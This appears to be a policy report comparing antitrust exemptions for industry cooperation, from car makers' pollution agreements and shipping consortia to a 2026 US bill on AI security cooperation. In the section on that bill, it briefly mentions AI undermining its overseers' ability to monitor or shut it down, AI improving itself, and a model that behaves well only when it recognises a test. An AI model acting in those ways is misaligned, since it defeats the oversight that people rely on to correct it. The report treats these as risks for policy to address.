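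The ACCC was no longer satisfied that the agreement did enough to protect breastfeeding to justify the restriction, though it did not reject that goal. The fixed term mattered because it made the companies defend the agreement again with current evidence. An AI agreement that covered only public releases could have the same weakness if developers kept using the restricted models internally or sold access to them under another name.

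### Three developers ask for 60 days

Suppose three frontier developers find that their newest models can exploit a flaw in software that controls power stations. The software's maker needs 60 days to fix it and distribute the update. The developers want to agree that, until then, none of them will release a model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test.

| | Section 708 | Australian authorisation |
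|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | About three weeks at best; months at FEMA's pace | Days for interim authorisation; usually up to six months for a full decision |
| **Expertise** | Depends on which agency the President chooses | Strong on competition; the ACCC would need outside advice on AI and security |
| **Secrecy** | Closed meetings possible, but with public notice and a published finding | Public register, with confidential details left out |
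| **Risk of political favour** | High, because political appointees choose the agreement and the participants | Lower, because any company can apply, rivals can object and a tribunal can review |

#### The request under section 708

The developers would first have to persuade an official to start the process. If the ten-day and seven-day periods ran one after the other, the drafting meeting would be on day 17. If the text, certificate and finding took another four days, protection would begin on day 21, with 39 of the 60 days left. FEMA took 97 days from announcing its public meeting to publishing the final text. At that pace, the agreement would not be ready until more than a month after the flaw was fixed.

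Section 708 has a faster procedure for some emergencies, which removes the requirement to consult the Attorney General and the FTC ten days in advance. It applies only if the President personally determines that an agreement is necessary because of an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". A flaw that nobody has exploited has not yet degraded anything, so the developers could probably use the faster procedure only after the kind of attack they were trying to prevent.

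The defence covers the government-led talks to develop an agreement, but not a delay that starts before the agreement takes effect. During those first three weeks, each developer could decide on its own to wait. But if all three waited while discussing a joint delay, subscribers could cite the talks as evidence of an unapproved agreement. If the government asked each developer separately to wait, it would be easier to prove that they decided independently, but the request would not give them immunity.

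The Attorney General would then have to consider milder options. The developers might be able to release the models with the hacking ability blocked, or give them only to the software's maker and the power companies. A delay limited to models that could exploit this particular flaw would be easier to approve than one covering every new model. The finding would be harder to justify if another frontier developer was about to release an equally capable model.

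A standing agreement could save much of this time. The government could recruit the developers, settle the rules for handling data and draft a plan for delayed releases before any emergency. FEMA wrote its agreement to cover any pandemic during the agreement's five-year term for much the same reason. Delaying a release would still require a written finding from the Attorney General, but prepared officials might complete that in days. The AI security bill now before Congress would also shorten the wait, by requiring companies only to notify the government.

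#### The request in Australia

The ACCC could grant interim authorisation within days, as it did for the supermarkets. The developers would apply, hold back their models for 60 days and then withdraw the application, so the ACCC might never make a final judgment on whether the public benefit outweighed the harm. Developers who did this several times in a row could slow the market considerably without the ACCC making that judgment.

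If the ACCC applied the full test, it would weigh fewer attacks on power stations against a two-month delay for customers. The case for approval would be strong if each developer would wait only if the others did, and if no other company was likely to release an equally capable model in the meantime. Open-weight models trail by some months in hacking ability, so 60 days could be enough to fix the flaw before they caught up. A general delay of a year would last longer than that lead and be much harder to defend.

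Authorisation would protect the developers only under Australian law. They release models worldwide, so American subscribers could still sue in California. Australia's system is more useful to them as an example of how Congress could design an exemption than as a way to avoid liability under US antitrust law.

#### Secrecy and political favour

Publicity could be dangerous in this case, because an attacker who learned which software had the flaw could exploit the flaw before the repair was ready. Section 708 lets officials close a drafting meeting to the public, but they still have to announce its time, place and nature a week ahead. They could describe the subject as "security of advanced AI systems" without naming the software, but attackers might still draw conclusions from the sudden announcement. The ACCC can leave confidential material off its public register, but outsiders can then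 do less to help it check the companies' claims.

The ACCC would know less than a security agency about whether the flaw was serious and whether 60 days was a reasonable time to fix it. Section 708 lets the President give the job to a department with the right experts, although FEMA's experience shows that an agency can have the legal authority without enough trained staff. In both countries, the people who best understood the danger would probably work for the developers asking for protection.

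The main weakness of section 708 is that it leaves room for political favouritism. An administration could start an agreement for companies it liked and ignore a similar request from others. It could also threaten to end an agreement, and with it the antitrust defence, to get unrelated concessions. As safeguards, Congress required that participants be "reasonably representative" of the industry, that officials keep transcripts, and that the FTC be involved throughout. But no company can force the government to start an agreement. The developers may find it hard to get even a narrow 60-day agreement, given the Trump administration's response to their request for a broad exemption.

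## Car makers' agreements on pollution control

Two groups of car makers worked together on pollution-control technology without the kind of official approval that section 708 agreements and Australian authorisations involve. The US government accused the American group of agreeing to delay the technology, and the European Commission found that the German group had agreed not to use it to the full.

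### The American agreements on smog

By 1952 it was clear that cars contributed to air pollution, and the American car makers began joint work on the problem in 1953. On 1 July 1955 they signed a cross-licensing agreement through their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. Each company could then use the others' patents on pollution controls without paying royalties.

In January 1969 the Department of Justice sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying other people's patents on them, as the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recounts in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*. Fifteen states filed a similar complaint in August 1970, which sets out the alleged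 terms in more detail (State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970)). According to the states, the companies had agreed to:

- do all their work on pollution controls "on a non-competitive basis";
- install the equipment only on a date that they had all accepted;
- appraise outsiders' patents jointly, and insist that an inventor who licensed one of them offer the others equally good terms;
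- restrict publicity about their research.

These terms would have removed most of the reward for developing a better device first. Suppose one car maker had spent $10 million on such a device. Acting alone, it could have charged its rivals to use the patent, advertised a cleaner car and sold it a year before anyone else. Under the alleged terms, its rivals would have used the device for free, and it would have had to limit its publicity and wait for the common date. It would have paid the whole $10 million and gained no more than a company that had done no research.

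Car buyers had little reason to pay extra for cleaner exhaust, because most of the benefit went to other people. So the pressure on car makers had to come mainly from governments, and regulators struggle to require a device that no company admits it can make.

Sharing patents spreads a finished invention quickly. General Motors, for example, developed a device for the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, and the whole industry could use it royalty-free, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. But a patent pool also weakens each member's reason to pay for the next invention.

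### Three alleged delays

The first alleged delay involved the crankcase device, which piped the gases that collect in the crankcase back into the cylinders to burn and added only $5 to $10 to the price of a car. The companies fitted it to new cars for California first. The states alleged that in 1961 the companies agreed not to fit it elsewhere until the 1963 models, although they could have done so for the 1962 models and some were willing.

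The federal government had threatened to seek legislation unless the companies fitted the device to all their 1964 models. Time's *Autos Blow by Blow* reported that they had gone "one better" by choosing 1963, which looked generous to outsiders. Companies can therefore promise more than a government has asked for and still move more slowly than one of them would have alone.

The second alleged agreement, in late 1962 and 1963, delayed an improvement to the same device. California's pollution control board had indicated that it would make the improvement compulsory.

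The third dispute was about exhaust controls, which California required on new cars from the 1966 model year. According to the Justice Department, car company executives falsely claimed that it would be "technologically impossible" to fit them to all 1966 models. Outside suppliers were already working on the problem. Two partnerships had applied for state approval in 1961, according to the California Air Resources Board, and by July 1964 the state had approved four devices from outside the car industry (Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California*). The car makers did fit exhaust controls to their 1966 models, but the Department said they did so only because outsiders had developed similar devices.

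The suppliers had spent about $20 million, according to Time's *Autos*, to enter a market that existed only because of California's law. They had no reason to protect the car makers' timetable, and the state could test the car makers' claims against their devices. But they were taking a large risk, because the car makers, their main potential customers, could decide to make their own controls. A regulator cannot always count on outsiders to take that risk.

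Nobody proved any of these delays in court. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment, though a Justice Department memo had recommended criminal prosecution, according to a list of documents in Care for Crash Victims' *1970s polution control efforts*. California's board had recorded in 1964 that General Motors and Ford "actively cooperated" with the state. The government's account of the exhaust controls is still persuasive, because the companies did what they had called impossible soon after outsiders showed it could be done.

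### The consent decree and its revision

The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court turns into a binding order. The companies admitted nothing. The decree, which appears in an appendix to State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls, restricting publicity about research, or jointly assessing outsiders' patents. They had to leave the 1955 agreement within 120 days and license its existing patents free to anyone who asked. They could not pool future patents. The decree therefore made their existing inventions more widely available and restored the reward for developing new ones.

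The companies could still share basic research on emissions, testing methods, and test results for nearly finished devices. These resemble the activities that AI developers want to carry out together, and the government accepted them even among companies it suspected of a conspiracy. It was stricter about lobbying. The companies needed an agency's written permission to tell it jointly whether, or how soon, they could meet a standard.

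The bans on joint statements and on exchanging confidential information were due to expire after ten years unless the Department asked the court to extend them. In 1981 the judge withdrew approval of an agreement not to renew them because the Department had not published the explanation that the law required, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). The court then replaced the decree with the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which allowed the companies to do lawful joint research and make joint statements to regulators. They could also pool future patents if they sent the Department a copy of the agreement. The ban on agreed delays stayed in force for the new judgment's five-year term.

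The settlement made it harder for victims to claim damages because a consent decree, unlike a judgment after a trial, did not count as evidence in their own lawsuits. Several states, cities and counties tried to join the government's case to block the settlement, but the judge refused. In 1976 an appeals court dismissed suits by 22 states and others over the alleged conspiracy (ELR's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976)).

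Treble damages are also poorly suited to harm from pollution, because they compensate for injury to "business or property" and not for illness. A person whose lungs were damaged by smog could not recover for that under antitrust law, while an AI subscriber who overpaid by five dollars has at least a recognisable claim. Private lawsuits are therefore likely to do more to deter companies from jointly delaying a product than from jointly neglecting its safety.

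### The German agreement on tank sizes

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which are harmful gases. Adding a urea solution called AdBlue to the exhaust can remove about 90% of them, according to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but drivers dislike having to refill the tank sooner. A bigger tank avoids this but takes up space.

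Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held technical meetings about these systems. Between June 2009 and October 2014, they agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. They also exchanged their assumptions about average fluid consumption, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to the companies from its competition department.

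The agreed tank size and refill distance together limit how much fluid a car can use, although neither is a measure of pollution. If a 16-litre tank has to last 16,000 kilometres, the car can use an average of one litre per 1,000 kilometres. A company that wants to use 1.5 litres to clean the exhaust better would have to depart from the agreement, either by fitting a 24-litre tank or by requiring a refill about every 10,700 kilometres.

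On 8 July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen €502.3 million and BMW €372.8 million, about €875 million in total. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first EU cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development, according to DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021). The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because the case was novel (Reed Smith, *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising*, 2021).

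As far as this case was concerned, the companies obeyed the legal limits on emissions, but they broke competition law by agreeing not to compete to do better than the law required. The Commission had no indication that they had coordinated the use of illegal devices to cheat emissions tests. It dropped a separate charge about filters for petrol cars because the evidence was too weak.

All three groups acknowledged taking part, so the agreement's existence is much better established than in the American case, but its effect on air pollution is not. The Commission treated the agreement as an infringement "by object", roughly the EU's counterpart to the per se rule, so it did not have to prove that any car polluted more as a result. BMW Group maintains that its tanks were well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognised this in its decision.

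### What the German companies could do together

In its letter, the competition department also listed eight kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further. The law firm Slaughter and May thought the Commission wanted to avoid discouraging legitimate joint work.

| Cooperation | Main reason for not pursuing it |
|---|---|
| Software platform for dosing the fluid | Each company adapted it separately to its own models |
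| Joint development of liquid-based systems | Each company could still develop other technologies |
| Standard filler neck for the tank | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, with no apparent loss of cleaning |
| Common specifications for parts | They set minimum requirements, which each company could exceed |
| Quality standards for the fluid | Suppliers could make one product for all the cars |
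| Common strategy for refill warnings | Customers were unlikely to choose a car by its warning system |
| Planning a supply network for the fluid | The cars needed one, and companies pooled only anonymised, aggregated data on demand |
| Joint position on future emissions laws | It was limited to influencing legislation, not conduct in the market |

The letter gives the department's view, not a formal Commission decision, but it is unusually useful guidance because it separates lawful from unlawful cooperation by the same companies, on the same technology, within a single engineering project. It is also more lenient on joint lobbying than the original American decree.

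### A minimum or a ceiling

The two cases suggest a test for safety agreements. An agreement sets a minimum if it requires every company to do at least a certain amount but leaves each free to do more, do it sooner and tell customers about it. If it prevents a company from doing any of these things, it sets a ceiling. The German specifications for parts were a minimum, while the tank sizes and refill distances worked as a ceiling. The installation dates allegedly agreed in the American case were also a ceiling, because they limited how soon a company could act.

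A ceiling can be hard to spot when it comes from a combination of terms. For example, AI developers might agree to begin a shared safety test on 1 March and release their models on 15 March. Neither date looks like a limit on safety, but together they prevent anyone from testing for more than two weeks before release. A rule that everyone must test for at least two weeks would instead set a minimum.

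Companies also need a reason to do more than the minimum. Under the American patent pool, a company could still invent a better device, but it would pay for the work and its rivals would benefit. AI developers could face the same problem if they shared every safety technique for free, though a good reputation for safety may still win a developer customers. The benefit of sharing is likely to outweigh any loss of incentive for urgent warnings, but this is less certain for expensive research that takes years.

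This test is more useful for ruling agreements out than for approving them. Officials have little reason to exempt an agreement on safety grounds if it prevents companies from being safer. An agreement that passes can still be unlawful, because a minimum standard can restrict competition and *Professional Engineers* rules out safety as an excuse.

### Slowing the remedy and slowing the hazard

The American car makers allegedly held back pollution-control devices while they kept selling polluting cars, whereas a coordinated delay in AI would hold back the hazardous product itself. The closest equivalent would have been an agreement in 1961 not to sell any car without a crankcase device. That would have restricted sales and made cars slightly more expensive, but also made the air cleaner.

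The car cases are therefore poor evidence that delaying a dangerous AI model would make people less safe. The difference is clearest for a short delay with a specific purpose, such as the 60-day wait for a repair to power-station software. That agreement would set a minimum for safety, because each developer could wait longer than 60 days and keep improving its safeguards in the meantime.

The difference is less clear when the same model is both hazard and remedy, as Claude Mythos Preview was. If developers had agreed to stop building such models, they would have held back defences against hackers as well as the attacks. A new model may also have better safeguards than the one it replaces, so delaying it could keep customers on the riskier version for longer.

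A delay can also weaken the incentive to work on safety if it ends for everyone on the same day. Suppose three developers agree to release nothing before 1 June. A developer that makes its model safe by 1 April gains nothing by finishing early, just as a car maker with a working device gained nothing before the common installation date. The incentive returns if each developer may release its model as soon as it passes an agreed test. The test would have to be demanding and run by someone other than the developers, since all of them would profit from an easy one.

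AI developers' motives for delay would differ only partly from the car makers'. Car makers saved money by postponing pollution controls, whereas AI developers would lose sales by postponing a model, which makes their concern about safety more believable. But if all the leading developers waited, each could spend less on the next model and keep charging for the current one without losing customers to a rival with a better model.

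Car makers and AI developers both know more than the government about what is technically possible in their industries. California learned that exhaust controls were feasible when outside suppliers built them. An AI regulator might similarly learn which safeguards are feasible from a developer outside the agreement or from an independent evaluator with access to the models. It could also borrow a rule from the 1969 decree and require each developer to report separately which safeguards it could install and by when. The regulator might then find out if one developer could move sooner than the rest.

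## Exemptions overtaken by market change: container shipping and health insurance

Container shipping companies had an exemption from EU competition law for 29 years, and American health insurers had one from federal antitrust law for almost 76. In both cases the market changed a great deal while the rules stayed much the same, though neither exemption was about safety. The shipping exemption expired in April 2024. The insurance exemption had no expiry date, and Congress did not remove health insurers from it until January 2021.

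### Why carriers share ships

Container shipping companies, or carriers, run their ships to a timetable. A weekly service between northern Europe and East Asia needs 11 or 12 large ships, according to *UK competition law* (2024), a report by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Few carriers can fill that many on their own, so carriers form consortia, which are agreements to run a service jointly. If three carriers each provide four ships, each can use a third of the space on all 12 and offer its customers a sailing every week, instead of one every three weeks with only its own ships. Each carrier still sets its own prices. An alliance is a larger consortium that covers many routes.

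Carriers used to cooperate much more closely, meeting in "conferences" from the 1870s to fix common prices. In 1986 the EU exempted these conferences too, on the theory that stable prices made services reliable. The European Commission later found no causal link between price fixing and reliability, and the EU ended that exemption in October 2008.

The Commission first exempted consortia in 1995 and adopted the final version of the rules in 2009. Large ships carry each container more cheaply, but small carriers could not afford or fill them. The three biggest carriers, Maersk, MSC and CMA CGM, were then outside the alliances, and smaller companies pooled their ships to compete with them. The Commission therefore expected the exemption to increase competition.

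A consortium had to meet three conditions. Its members' combined market share could not exceed 30%. They could not fix prices, divide up customers or limit capacity except to adjust to changes in demand. Each member had to be free to leave, usually at six months' notice.

### Five renewals in a shrinking industry

The Commission renewed or replaced the exemption in 2000, 2005, 2009, 2014 and 2020. Meanwhile, the carriers were buying one another. The CMA reports that the 20 largest had 48% of the world's container capacity in 1996 and have 91% now. The table compares the market in 2009 with the Commission's findings in its last review, the *Evaluation of Commission Regulation (EC) N° 906/2009* (2023).

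| Around 2009 | 2020 to 2023 |
|---|---|
| More than 20 carriers on each of the main routes from Europe to Asia and North America | Members of three alliances supplied almost all capacity between Europe and the Far East |
| The three largest carriers stayed outside the alliances | The nine largest carriers all belonged to one |
| Smaller carriers used consortia to compete with the largest | Every consortium serving the EU included at least one of the five largest |
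| Too many ships and poor profits | A shortage of ships and record profits until 2022, then falling prices |

Much of this had already happened by the 2019 review, but the Commission still renewed the exemption for four years. It assumed, as in earlier reviews, that consortia benefited customers, and looked for signs that they no longer did. It found none, because carriers' costs and customers' prices had both fallen by about 30% since 2014. It was also unsure how many agreements the exemption covered, estimating that between 9 and 29 of some 64 consortia were under the 30% limit.

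### What the Commission measured in 2023

The pandemic made it much harder to assume that customers were benefiting. An index of freight prices from Shanghai rose from 898 in December 2019 to nearly 5,000 two years later. The share of ships arriving on time fell from 78% in 2019 to 36% in 2021. Carriers made an estimated $296 billion in 2022. This time the Commission began by properly counting the exempt consortia, and it asked for evidence that consortia helped customers.

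About 43 consortia served EU ports in 2020, and only 13 were within the 30% market-share limit on every route they served. None of the three global alliances qualified for the exemption. In 11 of the 13, at least one member also belonged to a consortium above the limit on the same route, so that member already had to check the other consortium's agreement under ordinary competition law. The remaining two ran between northern Europe and West Africa, and larger carriers have since bought the small carriers in them.

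These overlapping memberships also made the share limit a poor measure of market power. Suppose carriers A, B and C have 12%, 10% and 15% of a route. A shares ships with B in one consortium and with C in another. The consortia have combined shares of 22% and 27%, so both qualify, although A links three companies with 37% of the market. In 2008 the Commission proposed counting all three companies together in such cases, but it dropped the idea. Under the proposed rule, no consortium would have qualified in 2020. AI developers who formed overlapping safety partnerships could stay under a share limit in the same way.

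The limit also did not cover related markets. By 2022 the four largest carriers were among the world's ten largest operators of port terminals, and some had moved into freight forwarding, the business of arranging transport for cargo owners. A share limit for AI developers that counted only sales of models would similarly leave out their ties to cloud companies.

### What carriers and customers said

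Carriers told the Commission that the exemption gave them legal certainty and saved them money, especially the smaller ones. Their detailed answers did not support this well. They disagreed about which agreements counted as consortia and how to define a route. Some did not know how much cargo their partners carried, which they needed to calculate the combined share. Nearly half could not estimate what compliance cost them, and those who could gave very small figures. No carrier named the exemption as a factor in its decision to join a consortium.

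Of the 33 cargo owners, freight forwarders and other transport users who answered the open consultation, 24 opposed renewing the exemption. The other nine would have accepted renewal with changes, such as a requirement to pass savings on through lower prices. All seven trade unions that replied also opposed renewal. Ports complained that they had to invest in facilities for ever larger ships without knowing whether the carriers would keep coming.

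Customers and carriers also disagreed about cancelled sailings. The exemption banned agreements to limit capacity but let carriers adjust capacity to demand, and the two can look alike. The Global Shippers Forum, which represents cargo owners, told the CMA that carriers used this freedom to remove sailings and protect their profits. Carriers blamed congested ports and a surge in demand. An AI exemption that allowed delays for safety but banned other limits on output would invite the same argument. Outsiders would find it harder to judge than the shipping dispute, where they can at least see how many ships are sailing.

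### Benefits that nobody could isolate

The carriers submitted two statistical studies. They used the first to argue that consortia were good for customers in normal times. But consortia have existed for as long as container shipping has, so there was no market without them to use as a comparison. The direction of cause was also unclear. Cargo at a port increased after an alliance began to call there, but the alliance might have chosen the port because it expected more cargo.

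The second study attributed the pandemic prices to fuel costs, demand and congestion. The Commission agreed that these factors probably affected prices more than consortia did, but it did not accept the study as proof that consortia had kept prices down. Prices had swung so widely without returning to a stable level that the statistical method was largely invalid. The CMA reviewed an econometric report from the carriers and found that consortia appeared to lower prices in some versions of the model and to have no effect in others.

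Carriers also claimed an environmental benefit, since large, full ships burn less fuel per container. EU law required them to show that consortia were indispensable to that benefit. The Commission was not persuaded, because international and EU rules already required carriers to cut emissions. AI developers could face the same objection in Europe. If a law already requires them to test their models for dangerous abilities, they will find it hard to argue that the testing depends on an agreement that restricts competition.

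In October 2023 the Commission decided to let the exemption lapse. It explained in *Expiry of Commission Regulation (EC) No 906/2009* (2023) that the exemption no longer helped smaller carriers compete with larger ones. The evidence on whether consortia benefited customers was inconclusive. Mondaq reports that Didier Reynders, then the competition commissioner, said the exemption was "no longer adapted" to new market conditions.

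### Britain changes its mind

Britain kept a copy of the exemption after leaving the EU, and in January 2023 the CMA proposed to renew it. Customers objected that they were not seeing the benefits, and the CMA examined the exemption more closely. By November it had reversed its position in a provisional decision, also called *UK competition law* (2023), and it confirmed the reversal in February 2024.

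The CMA asked whether it could be sufficiently certain that consortia did more good than harm, and whether an exemption had enough advantages over letting companies assess their own agreements. The World Shipping Council, which represents carriers, called the first test "impossibly high". The CMA replied that it did not need to show that consortia were harmful. It said it could decline to give a whole category of agreements an automatic exemption if the evidence was ambiguous, and that individual agreements could still be lawful.

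On the second question, the Council disputed how to count consortia that serve several routes. It counted 27 of the 59 consortia on European routes as within the limit, 29 as above it and three as uncertain. Even by that count, about half the consortia were already operating without the exemption.

The British decision is only partly independent evidence that the exemption had failed. Every consortium that called at British ports also called at EU ports, so once the EU had decided to end its exemption, a British one would have saved carriers very little work. In January 2023, when the EU might still have renewed its exemption, the CMA had also taken seriously a warning that ships would bypass Britain if only Britain dropped the exemption.

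### Cooperation without the exemption

The exemption expired on 25 April 2024 (Hill Dickinson, *Block exemption for liner shipping consortia expires and will not be renewed*, 2024). This did not make consortia illegal, but carriers now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the general conditions of EU law, or use the EU's block exemption for specialisation and joint production agreements, whose market-share limit is lower, at 20%. A statement from the carriers' side, *Liner shipping vessel sharing agreements to be regulated* (Cision, 2023), described the change in much the same way when the Commission announced it.

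The large carriers kept cooperating after the EU's announcement. Three months later, in January 2024, Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd agreed to share ships on a new network, which they began running in February 2025. Hapag-Lloyd's former partners formed a new alliance that same month. Maersk's older alliance with MSC did end, but the two companies had announced that in January 2023, and Maersk said regulators had nothing to do with it.

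None of the global alliances had qualified for the exemption, however, so their survival is weak evidence of what its expiry changed. It mainly confirms that large companies will cooperate without an exemption if it is profitable, as the 30 consortia above the limit had already shown in 2020. The 13 exempt consortia are a better test of the expiry's effect. Almost all of them had members that were already assessing another agreement on the same route, so the extra legal work was probably small.

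This is mildly encouraging for AI developers who want to run joint tests without a new statute. But American developers, unlike European carriers, face treble damages and cannot rely on a general legal exception for beneficial agreements.

### The insurance exemption of 1945

For most of US history, the states regulated insurance. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1869 that an insurance policy was not commerce, so the Sherman Act did not cover the industry when Congress passed it in 1890. Fire insurers openly set prices together. In 1944 the Court held in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*, a case against almost 200 fire insurers, that federal antitrust law applied to them.

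States feared losing their power to regulate and tax insurers, and Congress responded within a year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act. Under the Act, federal antitrust law applies to "the business of insurance" only to the extent that state law does not regulate it. Boycotts, coercion and intimidation remain illegal. Congress gave the states until 1948 to adopt their own rules, but it set no date for the exemption to end.

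Letting insurers cooperate also had an economic rationale. An insurer has to set its price before it knows what claims it will pay, and a small insurer has too few past claims to predict future ones well. Suppose one policyholder in 1,000 has a serious fire each year. An insurer with 2,000 policies expects two fires but could easily have none or five. If 100 such insurers combine their records, they expect 200 fires, and the actual number will usually be within about 15% of that. AI developers have a similar reason to pool reports of rare but serious incidents, since each company may see only one or two.

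This argument justifies sharing records of past losses but not agreeing on prices, though the Act could protect both. Courts generally required only that a state have rules on the subject, not that it enforce them well. By contrast, companies that rely on a section 708 defence agreement must show that the government actively supervised it.

### Why Congress removed health insurance only

In 1945 Congress was mainly concerned with fire insurance, and health insurance was still a young business. By 2021 a few large companies dominated health insurance in many parts of the country. An insurer with millions of members can learn from its own claims, so it has less need for its rivals' records. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 had also set detailed federal rules for health insurance, which weakened the argument for leaving its regulation entirely to the states.

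The Competitive Health Insurance Reform Act, signed on 13 January 2021, applies federal antitrust law to health insurers, including dental insurers. They may still jointly collect and distribute data on past losses, estimate how claims from past years will develop, carry out actuarial work that does not restrain trade, and draw up optional standard policy forms. Congress therefore kept the exemption only for cooperation that the economic argument supports.

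Other kinds of insurance kept the full exemption. Small property insurers still depend heavily on pooled records, which is a reason to treat them differently, but it doesn't explain why they need protection for more than the activities that Congress preserved for health insurers. The difference is probably partly political, because health premiums were a national issue and a bill limited to health insurance drew less opposition.

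The change exposed health insurers to fewer new lawsuits than its name suggests. In 1979 the Supreme Court had already ruled that a Texas health insurer's agreements with pharmacies on drug prices were not "the business of insurance", so the exemption did not cover them. The government had also blocked two large mergers of health insurers in 2017. In October 2020, before the change, Blue Cross Blue Shield companies agreed to pay $2.67 billion to settle subscribers' claims that the companies had divided up territories, while denying wrongdoing. The new law matters most for joint decisions on premiums and policy terms. Its effect on premiums is hard to isolate because it came into force during the pandemic, when patients first postponed treatment and then returned for it.

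### Who has to prove what

The House of Representatives voted 406 to 19 in 2010 to end the exemption for health insurers, and 416 to 7 in 2017, but neither bill became law. Because the exemption had no expiry date, it continued until its critics could get a bill through both chambers and past the president. If it had been set to expire, insurers would have needed to get a bill through the same process to keep it.

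The shipping exemption always had an expiry date, but for most of its life the date had little effect because the Commission presumed that consortia were beneficial. In 2023 the Commission required carriers to demonstrate the benefit, and they could not. It did not find that exempt consortia had caused the high prices, and wrote that the supply chain's weaknesses "cannot and should not be attributed" to them. If critics had still had to prove harm, the Commission would probably have renewed the exemption a sixth time on the same inconclusive evidence.

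The expiry date did force officials to make a decision they could otherwise have put off. The Commission could already withdraw the exemption from individual consortia, and it had named overlapping membership as a particular reason for doing so. Eleven of the 13 exempt consortia had such overlaps, yet the Commission reports no recent enforcement against any consortium. The expiry also did little damage, because carriers had six months' warning and could fall back on general law. Companies that relied on the US cybersecurity exemption had much less warning before it lapsed.

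Carriers had a large influence on the reviews. They held most of the data and paid for the main studies. But their customers were also companies, with trade associations and lawyers, and the CMA reversed its proposal after hearing from them. AI subscribers are less organised, and many of the people a dangerous model could harm are not customers, so an authority reviewing an AI exemption might hear mostly from the developers.

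The Commission could also end the exemption fairly easily because carriers hardly used it. AI developers who had built their release schedules around a legal right to delay together would have much more to lose, and would probably fight harder to keep that right.

### Judging an exemption by disasters that did not happen

Freight prices and insurance premiums change every month, so reviewers have a lot of data, even if they cannot agree on the causes. Reviewers of an agreement to prevent a catastrophe have much less. If cooperation between developers halved the yearly chance of an AI disaster from 2% to 1%, the chance of five years without a disaster would rise only from about 90% to 95%. A reviewer who saw five years without a disaster would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the agreement worked.

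The Commission's 2023 standard would be hard to meet in those conditions. Developers with a useful agreement might lose their exemption because they could not prove they had prevented anything. If reviewers instead presumed a benefit, as the Commission used to, developers could keep a useless agreement for decades by pointing out that no disaster had happened.

Mistakes are also easier to correct in shipping and insurance than in AI safety. If shipping services had collapsed after April 2024, the Commission could have written a new exemption, and customers would have had some months of poor service. A disaster that followed the end of a safety agreement might be irreversible. That is a reason to be more careful about letting such an agreement lapse, but companies that want to keep a profitable agreement could make the same argument at every review.

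## The 2026 US bill on AI security cooperation

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) and Representatives Bob Latta (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill would exempt some AI safety coordination from antitrust law. One provision would let companies share information and assistance on certain AI risks, much as the 2015 cybersecurity law does for hacking. Another would let them agree to delay or limit AI systems, which the 2015 law does not allow.

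The sponsors mostly present the bill as a defence against distillation. Their one-page summary, Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese laboratories had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer, so companies that compared accounts could spot a campaign that each might miss alone. The press release, Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), describes the delay provision, but none of the sponsors and supporters it quotes mentions delay.

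### The six covered risks

The Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, protects cooperation only on a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". This means the potential for any of the following:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity that one of them controls, steals, distils, weaponises, develops or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens US national security.
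2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes its operators to lose control of it, with a likely significant effect on security, public health or safety.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible for it to monitor it, restrict it or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself, or substantially helps other AI to improve autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
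6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries.

The item on oversight fills the largest gap in the 2015 law. Under the bill, a researcher who found that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test could warn a rival company, because the definition explicitly includes deceptive and evasive activity.

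The bill also settles most of the doubt about distillation. Its definition of unauthorised access includes systematic querying designed to copy a model's abilities, so developers would not have to show that the copier had defeated a security control. But if the copier has no link to the four countries, developers would have to show a substantial risk of one of the other harms. An American start-up's distillation of a larger model to make a cheap customer-service chatbot would probably not meet that test. This limit is useful because without it the leading developers could use the exemption to act together against low-priced competitors.

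The list leaves out many other harms. Developers who wanted to agree on how chatbots should respond to suicidal users, or on how to limit AI-written fraud, would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

### Sharing and delaying

Under the sharing provision, two or more parties outside the federal government may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. The parties do not have to notify anyone or sign a contract. The recipient must use what it receives for a security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. A company that passed a rival's warning to its product team to help copy a feature would lose its protection. A start-up would need these controls before its researchers accepted a call from a competitor.

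Under the delay provision, companies may agree to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. They must first notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not have to wait for a reply, and the Department does not approve or reject the plan.

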